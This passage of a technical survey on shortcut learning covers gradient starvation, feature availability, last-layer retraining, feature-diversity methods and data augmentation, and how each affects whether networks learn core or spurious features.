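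Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values, probably because one class sits at 0 on the slab and the other at −1 or +1. If the two outer values are equally common, both classes have the same average, so there is no linear trend for the first gradient steps to follow.

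Most of this evidence comes from artificial or glued-together data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Networks may also not ignore the complex feature completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR respond to the photograph. Scrambling only tests what the predictions depend on, and a network can contain information that its predictions don't use. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests that this could happen because training makes the simple features grow faster, so the final layer would need very large weights to use the others.

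### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the first feature learned hinders learning of the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features of different strength.

The effect comes from the shape of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. With two classes, an example with margin $m$ has loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. At the start of training, $m$ is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once a single feature has raised the margin to 4, the factor is 0.018, so every other feature in that example receives about 28 times less gradient, however useful it would be. The shrinking gradient also makes the statistical skew fade slowly.

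A small experiment with points in a plane illustrates the effect. Two curved classes interlock so that no straight line separates them, and a two-layer network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. After a slight shift of the points leaves a narrow gap for a straight line, the network separates the classes along the horizontal axis only, and its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

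For the theory, Pezeshki and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a description of very wide networks whose output stays close to a linear function of their parameters throughout training. The kernel measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. In this approximation the output splits into separate directions, each with a strength $s_j$ and a final response $z_j^*$, which measures how much the trained network uses that direction. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

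$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature reduces the final use of the other. They prove that this happens to the weaker of two features when both contribute to the same examples and training uses cross-entropy.

If starvation is the cause, a network that cannot become very confident should learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. On Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy in the test environment from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour. When the digits were removed and only the colour was left, the ERM network and the decoupled one both scored 9.4%, as expected of models that rely on a cue that is reversed at test time. But the decoupled network had also learned shape, and usually relied on it when both cues were present. On CelebA,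 worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The Colored MNIST experiment used the test environment to choose the penalty, so these results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the method.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much gradient is lost. Suppose a network has fitted the spurious feature as well as it can, and that feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples. The best the network can do with this feature alone is to give the correct label a probability of $p$ on majority examples and $1-p$ on minority examples. The remaining errors are $1-p$ and $p$. Weighted by the size of each group, they add up to $2p(1-p)$, compared with $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for an untrained network. The gradient for the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

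$$4p(1-p).$$

This is 36% of the original gradient at $p = 0.9$, 19% at $p = 0.95$ and 4% at $p = 0.99$. It approaches zero as the correlation becomes perfect, as it is in MNIST-CIFAR. With an imperfect correlation and unlimited new data, starvation should only delay learning the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks eventually learned it even at $p = 0.99$. With a limited dataset, the delay led to lower accuracy.

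### Predictivity and availability

Gradient starvation explains why the feature a network learns first continues to dominate, but not which feature it learns first. In Pezeshki and colleagues' theory, a feature's strength combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies these two properties separately.

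Their data start from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Given a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, these follow a Gaussian distribution with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. The means set the predictivity, the probability that a feature's sign matches the label: a mean of 1.28 gives 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. The network receives a vector of 100 numbers,

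$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ amplify each feature and so set its availability. Amplification adds no information about the label, because a classifier can cancel it by using smaller weights.

Some use of the shortcut may be optimal, so the measure of bias has to allow for that. Hermann and colleagues apply each classifier to a grid of $n = 900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and compute

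$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the classifier assigns point $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, for example, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

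When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, so availability can outweigh predictivity. This bias toward the more available feature grew with network depth. It was also larger with non-linear activation functions than with linear ones, and a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

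To test the idea on images, the researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each shape to encode one feature. Here, a feature's availability was its pixel footprint, the area its shape covered. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew, although the circle's colour predicted the label no better than the square's. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive. This may be one reason networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

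Results on versions of the Waterbirds dataset support this explanation. As the background became more predictive of the bird's type in training, networks lost far more accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour reduced this drop in accuracy.

Hermann and colleagues also analyse two-layer networks with the NTK. They find no availability bias in linear networks. In networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs, the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$ has more influence. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the shortcut has the larger product once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It also relies on an approximate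 kernel and classes whose examples lie close together.

### A small advantage can grow quickly

In a non-linear network, a modest difference between features can become a large one. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network that receives each feature as a separate patch of the input. The network's alignment with a feature, $x_t$, grows as

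$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the strength of the feature and its correlation with the label. Because the growth depends on the square of $x_t$, the leader accelerates. Suppose two features start level and one has a value of $A$ 20% lower than the other. With small steps, by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown less than fivefold.

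Write $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ for the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $p$ again for the majority share. The network learns the spurious feature first if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2p-1).$$

In Waterbirds, where the correlation is 95%, a background only 4% stronger than the bird would meet this condition. At a 60% correlation, it would have to be 71% stronger. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even when the groups are unequal. Deng and colleagues prove that when the spurious feature is much stronger, worst-group accuracy is zero at the end of this early period. Their theorem does not cover later training.

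### A shortcut can block an XOR feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a two-layer ReLU network through a much longer stretch of training. Each input has $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match. The third value, $x_3$, is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share $q$ of examples, the minority. All other values are random.

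Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ carries any information about the label by itself, so a network has to find the right combination of the two. It can read the shortcut directly from $x_3$. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, and here every batch is new. The network therefore has no fixed set of minority examples to memorise. Training goes through three phases:

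1. **Alignment.** In a very short time, each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. Further steps then reinforce the weight.
2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is almost always just the value of $x_3$.
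3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about $+\bar\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average squared weight on $x_3$. As $\bar\gamma$ increases, the growth of the XOR weights falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$.

The theorem covers about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. After these steps, with high probability, majority accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ and minority accuracy is at most $d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0.

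The result requires the minority share $q$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. Late in training, the weights on $x_3$ grow at a rate roughly proportional to $e^{-\bar\gamma} - q$. The proof needs this rate to stay positive until $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ has fallen to about $1/\log d$, so $q$ must be smaller still. A fixed minority share, such as 5%, violates this condition once $d$ is large enough, although the first two phases do not depend on the condition.

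With a constant minority share, the weights on $x_3$ stop growing when $\bar\gamma$ reaches $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, the same confidence that Qiu and colleagues derive for the best classifier that uses only the spurious feature. Minority examples still produce gradient, so the XOR feature can catch up. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough minority, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly while retaining the spurious feature.

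LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and leave a full proof open. For a single idealised hidden unit, they derive the time at which the XOR weight overtakes the spurious one:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2q(1-q)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the XOR weight when the spurious weight levels off. With $w_0 = 0.001$, the formula gives these times, in units of $1/\eta$ steps:

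| Minority share $q$ | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

The time hardly changes between 25% and 10% but then rises steeply. Qiu and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that the strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the core feature took much longer to learn.

### Can early predictions identify the minority?

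If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early predictions should differ between majority and minority examples. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like linear models at the start of training. In the paper's data, each input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, the core feature contributes to the output in proportion to its squared magnitude times the share of examples in the class. The spurious feature contributes in proportion to its squared magnitude times the difference between its frequencies in the two classes.

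If two classes are equally large, the correlation is 95% and the features have equal magnitude, the core feature contributes 0.5 to the output and the spurious feature contributes 0.45. On a majority example, these add up to 0.95. On a minority example, the spurious feature points the other way, so the total is 0.05. The two groups are therefore easy to tell apart from the output, as long as noise is small compared with this gap.

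Slightly later, when the nearly linear model has converged, the noise in each feature also matters. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its noise level divided by its magnitude. On majority examples, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about $\sqrt{2}$ times the spurious feature's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. The network can then fit most of the data with the spurious feature alone.

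SPARE, a training method based on this result, clusters the examples of each class by the network's output after the first one or two epochs, then samples examples from small clusters more often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. Without group labels, SPARE also identified a previously unlabelled cue in a subset of ImageNet, where a network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects.

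Qiu and colleagues show that early separation does not always happen. They build features from functions of $+1$ and $-1$ values, which lets them control how hard each feature is to learn. One such function is parity, the product of several values, whose degree is the number of values multiplied. When the spurious feature was a parity of degree 4 and the core feature a parity of degree 10, the network learned the spurious feature first, and SPARE could identify the minority.

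The other type is a staircase function, the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. A network can learn it one term at a time, because learning each term makes the next easier to find. With staircases of degree 7 and 14, the network learned the spurious and core features at the same time. SPARE and a similar method then inferred minority groups that overlapped poorly with the real minority. Of the examples in at least one of the two sets, always fewer than half were in both. Retraining with the inferred groups did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look more reliable than they are, because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

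A spurious feature that is only slightly simpler than the core feature can still cause harm. In the parity experiments, the core feature took longer to learn even when the spurious one was nearly as complex.

### Large clusters and the tangent kernel

The most recent kernel account, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), explains learning speed by how training examples cluster. It defines features as eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which are patterns of output that training fits independently of one another. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

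Suppose the inputs form clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and its centre has length $m_k$. Let $v$ be the average variance within clusters. For a linear network, the eigenvalue of the cluster's feature and the size of its weight after training are

$$\lambda_k = v + \pi_k m_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2}.$$

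Take two majority clusters with 45% of the data each and two minority clusters with 5% each, all with centres of length 1.

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, majority ÷ minority | Final weight, majority ÷ minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

With tight clusters, the network learns the majority's feature much sooner than the other feature but ends up using both almost equally. It learns the two at similar speeds when the clusters are widely spread, but their final weights are very unequal. A network can therefore learn a feature first without relying on it most, although researchers often treat early learning as a sign of reliance.

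The formulas also show that gradient starvation cannot explain all shortcut learning. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one from squared-error training, which still favours large clusters. Lim and colleagues conclude that a preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. Spectral decoupling may still help, as it did on Colored MNIST, but it cannot remove the bias towards large clusters.

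### Disagreement about what makes a feature easy

Lim and colleagues find shortcut bias in linear networks, whereas Hermann and colleagues find none. These results conflict less than they appear to because they concern different quantities. Hermann and colleagues vary amplification, assume tightly packed classes in their theory, and subtract an optimal classifier's reliance in their experiments. Lim and colleagues vary cluster sizes and don't make this subtraction. Their formula for the final weights gives the best linear fit to the training distribution, so part of what they call bias is what ERM should produce on such data.

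The definitions of an easy feature also conflict. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it needs. By that measure, the two features in the amplification experiments are equally simple, since one threshold is enough for each. Networks still preferred the amplified one, so the shape of the decision boundary cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues' noise-to-signal ratio accounts for magnitude, but it treats every feature as a fixed direction in the input, so it cannot rank a linear feature against XOR, where no single direction predicts the label.

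Qiu and colleagues define a feature's complexity by the amount of computation that gradient-based training needs to learn it. This definition covers non-linear functions and distinguishes between ones that look alike. For example, the computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while for a staircase it grows only polynomially. However, the definition describes the outcome it is meant to explain, unless the amount of computation can be derived from theory in advance, as it can for parities and staircases.

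Lim and colleagues define a feature as available if the labels it would assign line up with the top eigenfunctions of the kernel. This measure can be applied to real photographs, and on both Waterbirds and CelebA it was higher for the shortcut than for the true label. But it depends on how many training examples share a feature, which Hermann and colleagues deliberately treated as separate from availability. Lim and colleagues also chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the comparison does not show that the measure could have identified the shortcut beforehand.

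## Does a network that relies on a shortcut also learn the core feature?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may recognise both birds and backgrounds but give the background too much weight. In that case, a developer can use a small balanced dataset to change only how the network weighs its features. If the network never learned to recognise the birds, reweighting can't help and the developer has to change the training. The scrambling test can't distinguish these cases.

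### Refitting the final layer

A typical image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which adds these numbers up with different weights for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, test what the extractor has learned by replacing the final layer:

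1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep the whole of the smallest group and cut the other groups down to the same size, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
3. Discard the final layer, run the balanced examples through the frozen extractor, and fit a logistic regression to the features that come out. A penalty on the size of the weights lets the fit drop features it doesn't need.
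4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table compares the result with ERM and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO gives high-loss groups more weight during training and needs group labels for the whole training set. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

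| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Refitted, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Refitted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The comparison gives refitting a slight advantage, because refitting trains on the group-labelled validation data, while group DRO uses that data only to choose settings. Still, a linear layer can't recover information that an extractor has discarded, so these extractors must have contained much of the core feature.

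Removing the background from the test images leads to the same conclusion. A network trained on Waterbirds with a 95% correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. Another network, trained without any minority examples, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94.0% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%.

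Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. The upper half of each image showed a zero or a one, and the lower half showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. Even so, a logistic regression on their frozen features could identify the lower image accurately if it showed a digit or clothing. For vehicles, the regression worked well when the correlation between the upper digit and the label was 95% or 99%, but not when it was 100%.

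Refitting also has limits in large networks. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Does robust training produce better features?

Izmailov and colleagues used the same refitting procedure to compare the features that different training methods produce. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. After refitting, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting.

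Refitting the final layer hardly improved the best group DRO networks, except those for satellite photographs, where it also adapted them to more recent images. The other networks' final layers were therefore already close to optimal. Group DRO seems to work mainly by weighting features better, and its feature extractor is about as good as the one from ERM.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why refitting had sometimes appeared to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both datasets from 0.05 to 1, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some earlier methods that didn't use group labels had improved the balance indirectly, by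 balancing the classes or giving more weight to examples the ERM network got wrong.

Refitting the final layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the entire network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. One would expect this if training on unbalanced data had already produced the necessary features.

### How much comes from pretraining?

Except for the stacked images, these results come from networks pretrained on a large general dataset, so the networks may have learned the core feature before they trained on data with the spurious correlation. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by refitting the final layer of a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when its earlier layers had also trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, a larger network, the figures were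 94.0% and 94.3%. Its pretraining dataset, ImageNet-22k, includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

High accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting is therefore weak evidence that ERM learns core features. Other datasets give better evidence. On CelebA, training the extractor on the dataset raised the best worst-group accuracy after refitting from 88.3% to 92.2%. Training also improved the features for satellite photographs and chest X-rays, despite the spurious correlations in those datasets.

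Networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and satellite photographs, even after refitting. Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 without pretraining used the core feature less on a modified version of Waterbirds. Starting from random weights hurt performance much less on CelebA, possibly because CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, so a network can learn more from the dataset itself.

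### Separate attention heads

Some networks represent the core and spurious features partly in different components. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them with several attention heads, which work in parallel and combine information from the patches in different ways. In *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023), Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained vision transformers on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matched the vehicle in 90% of images. They measured how well each head predicted the digit and the vehicle in images where the two were unrelated. Heads that predicted the vehicle well tended to predict the digit poorly, and vice versa, although many heads in the ERM network carried some information about both.

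To separate the features further, the researchers added a diversity penalty. For each head, they computed the gradient of the network's top prediction with respect to the input, as if only that head passed the signal on. The penalty sums the squared similarity of these gradients over pairs of heads, which pushes the heads to respond to different aspects of the image.

Finally, they pruned the network by setting the output of every head but one to zero and rescaling the remaining head's output. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test data.

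| Training | MNIST-CIFAR, all heads | MNIST-CIFAR, best head | Waterbirds, all heads | Waterbirds, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.9% | 64.4% | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| ERM with diversity penalty | 62.3% | 70.1% | 83.9% | 88.0% |

The figures for the best head are optimistic because Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested every head on labelled examples from the shifted distribution and kept the most accurate one, a method called "oracle selection". They describe the result as an upper bound on what a realistic selection rule could achieve. A developer who had those labels could also use them to refit the final layer.

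### When the core feature is noisy or barely learned

Deng and colleagues analyse a two-layer network in which the weights for the core feature barely change during training if the spurious feature is strong enough. Refitting then has very little of the core feature to amplify. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a shortcut can similarly suppress an XOR feature when the minority is vanishingly small.

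Noise in the core feature can also make refitting fail. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, study a two-layer linear network whose training target is a core signal plus noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. In training, the spurious feature equals the target plus noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$, but at test only the noise remains. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a share

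$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. Suppose the extractor outputs only this mixture. To restore the core signal at test, the new final layer has to multiply the mixture by $1/\alpha$, which also amplifies the useless spurious part. If $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 2$, the core feature's share is 0.8, and the spurious noise ends up with a weight of 0.25. If the two noise levels are swapped, the share is 0.2 and the noise gets a weight of 4.

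For extractors with more outputs, Ye, Zou and Zhang prove that after long training and refitting, the test error is at most $1 + \sigma_{\text{core}}^2/\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$ times the lowest possible error if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious feature. If the core feature is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the test error that can be far above the lowest possible error.

They tested this by flipping some labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, then refitting the final layer of each pretrained network before and after ERM training. With clean labels, ERM training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.8 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, ERM training lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points, so the network had better features before it trained on the task. ERM training began to reduce accuracy at about 6% noise, just above the 5% of training images in which the background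 contradicts the bird. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. These experiments define groups by the spurious feature alone, so their accuracies are not comparable with those in the first table.

The paper's remedy protects some of the pretrained features. It compresses them without using the labels, freezes the result as a quarter of the final features and trains the rest by ERM. At 10% label noise, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ERM. With clean labels, its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than ERM's.

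### FeAT: adding features while keeping old ones

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that specialised training objectives also depend on what ERM has learned. It studies the penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which discourages features for which the best final classifier differs between training environments. In the paper's two-layer convolutional network, ERM learns both the core and the spurious feature, and it learns the spurious one faster if it has the stronger correlation with the label. Applying a strong penalty from the start of training prevents the network from learning either feature. When the penalty is applied after ERM, it strengthens the core feature if ERM learned it well, but weakens it further if ERM learned it poorly.

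Their method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), therefore tries to make the extractor learn more features before anyone applies such a penalty. Unlike methods that join features from several training runs, it keeps training the same extractor:

1. Train the extractor $\varphi$ with a classifier $w_1$ by ERM.
2. Split the training examples by whether the network classifies them correctly. The correct ones form a retention set $R_1$, which represents features the network already uses. The errors form an augmentation set $A_1$, which should contain features it has missed.
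3. Attach a new classifier and continue training. In round $k$, the loss is

$$\max_{0 \le i < k} L_{A_i}(w_k \circ \varphi) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} L_{R_i}(w_i \circ \varphi),$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on set $S$ and $A_0$ is the whole training set.

4. Split the data again and repeat until a new classifier can no longer fit the training data well. Then average the classifiers.

The first term forces the extractor to learn whatever the new classifier needs for the hardest set. The second requires each old classifier to still work on the examples it used to get right, so the extractor can't replace one feature with another. The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the latest sets and classifier.

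On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers with the invariance penalty on frozen features. Accuracy in the test environment was 59.8% with ERM features and 70.6% with FeAT features, close to the 72.0% reached by a network trained without the misleading colour cue. An ordinary ERM classifier trained on the FeAT features scored only 17.3%, because it still relied on colour even though the extractor had learned shape. The more diverse features therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut only when the classifier was trained with the invariance penalty, not on average loss alone.

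Test accuracy also depended on the number of rounds. It was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three. In the third round, accuracy on the retention set fell from 88.1% to 43.8%, which suggests that the network was losing what it had learned.

The gains were smaller on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. With group DRO, FeAT features raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 71.3% on CivilComments and from 33.0% to 33.6% on satellite photographs. When the final layer was refit on data without the spurious correlation, FeAT features scored at most 1.6 points higher than ERM features on the five datasets tested. Either ERM had already learned most of the useful features, or FeAT did not learn the ones ERM had missed.

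### Underweighted or forgotten?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measure how much of the damage comes from each cause. They train one network on data with a shortcut and another on clean data. A third network combines early layers shaped by the shortcut data with later layers that learn from clean data. If $E$ is the error rate on clean test images, then

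$$E_{\text{shortcut}} - E_{\text{clean}} = (E_{\text{shortcut}} - E_{\text{mixed}}) + (E_{\text{mixed}} - E_{\text{clean}}).$$

The first bracket measures the damage that training the later layers on clean data can undo. The second measures "forgetting", the core information that the early layers lose and later layers can't recover. If the error rates were 30% with the shortcut, 15% for the mixed network and 10% with clean data, three quarters of the damage would be reversible.

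Tsoy and Konstantinov varied where they divided early layers from later ones in four kinds of image network, using watermarks, backgrounds and gender as shortcuts. No single block of layers accounted for all the damage. The shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and most of the forgetting occurred in the deeper layers. So when refitting the final layer fails, retraining several deeper layers on balanced data may still recover the core feature. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that the researchers advise against a general rule for which layers to change.

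Spurious information also appears early in audio networks. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests networks that classify sounds from one or five labelled examples per class. Accuracy was already lower with shifted background sounds when the classifier used only features from the first convolutional stage, and the gap grew to about 10 points when it used the final features.

Refitting the last layer has had limited success on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues often saw little improvement on chest X-rays with and without drains, and suggest that those networks already weighted their features well.

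Reweighting the learned features is most likely to be enough when the network has relevant pretraining, the training data include some minority examples, and the core feature predicts the label with little noise. Training is more likely to have to change when a much simpler shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, when the dataset is small and the network isn't pretrained, or when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. To check a pretrained network, developers can refit the final layer on the same balanced data before and after ERM training. If accuracy is lower afterwards, training has damaged the features as well as their weights.

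## How does data augmentation change which features are learned?

Refitting the final layer changes only how a network weighs features it has already learned. Data augmentation can change which features it learns, because the network trains on altered copies of the training examples from the start. Augmentation can weaken the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, or it can make the spurious feature harder to extract without changing the correlation.

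### Breaking the correlation

Suppose there are two backgrounds, and the background matches the label in a share $p$ of the training images. An augmentation then replaces the background in a share $q$ of the images with one picked by a coin toss. The new backgrounds match the label half the time, so the background's predictivity becomes

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.5$, this gives 0.725. In Waterbirds, the number of waterbirds on land would rise from 56 to about 306 out of 1,113.

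This augmentation helps with several problems from earlier sections. It raises the share of the gradient left for the core feature once the network has fitted the background, $4p(1-p)$, from 19% to 80%. It also reduces the geometric skew, because the 250 extra waterbirds on land are new images, not duplicates. Augmentation can also create minority examples where the training set has none. With $p = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, this lowers the predictivity to 0.75. Reweighting can't do this because there are no minority examples to give more weight to.

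The formula assumes that the user knows which part of the image to randomise and can do so without damaging the rest.

### Making a feature harder to learn

Blurring a photograph of a cow on grass removes the grass's fine texture, so a network has more trouble detecting the grass and the cow becomes relatively easier to learn. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how augmentation changes the order in which a network learns features.

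Each input in the model is a set of patches. One patch contains $y v_k$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $v_k$ is one of $K$ core features, such as the left-facing and right-facing views of a cow. Feature $k$ occurs in a share $\rho_k$ of the $n$ training examples. Another patch contains random noise, which differs in every example and has typical length $\sigma$. A two-layer convolutional network can therefore fit an example either by learning its core feature or by memorising its noise.

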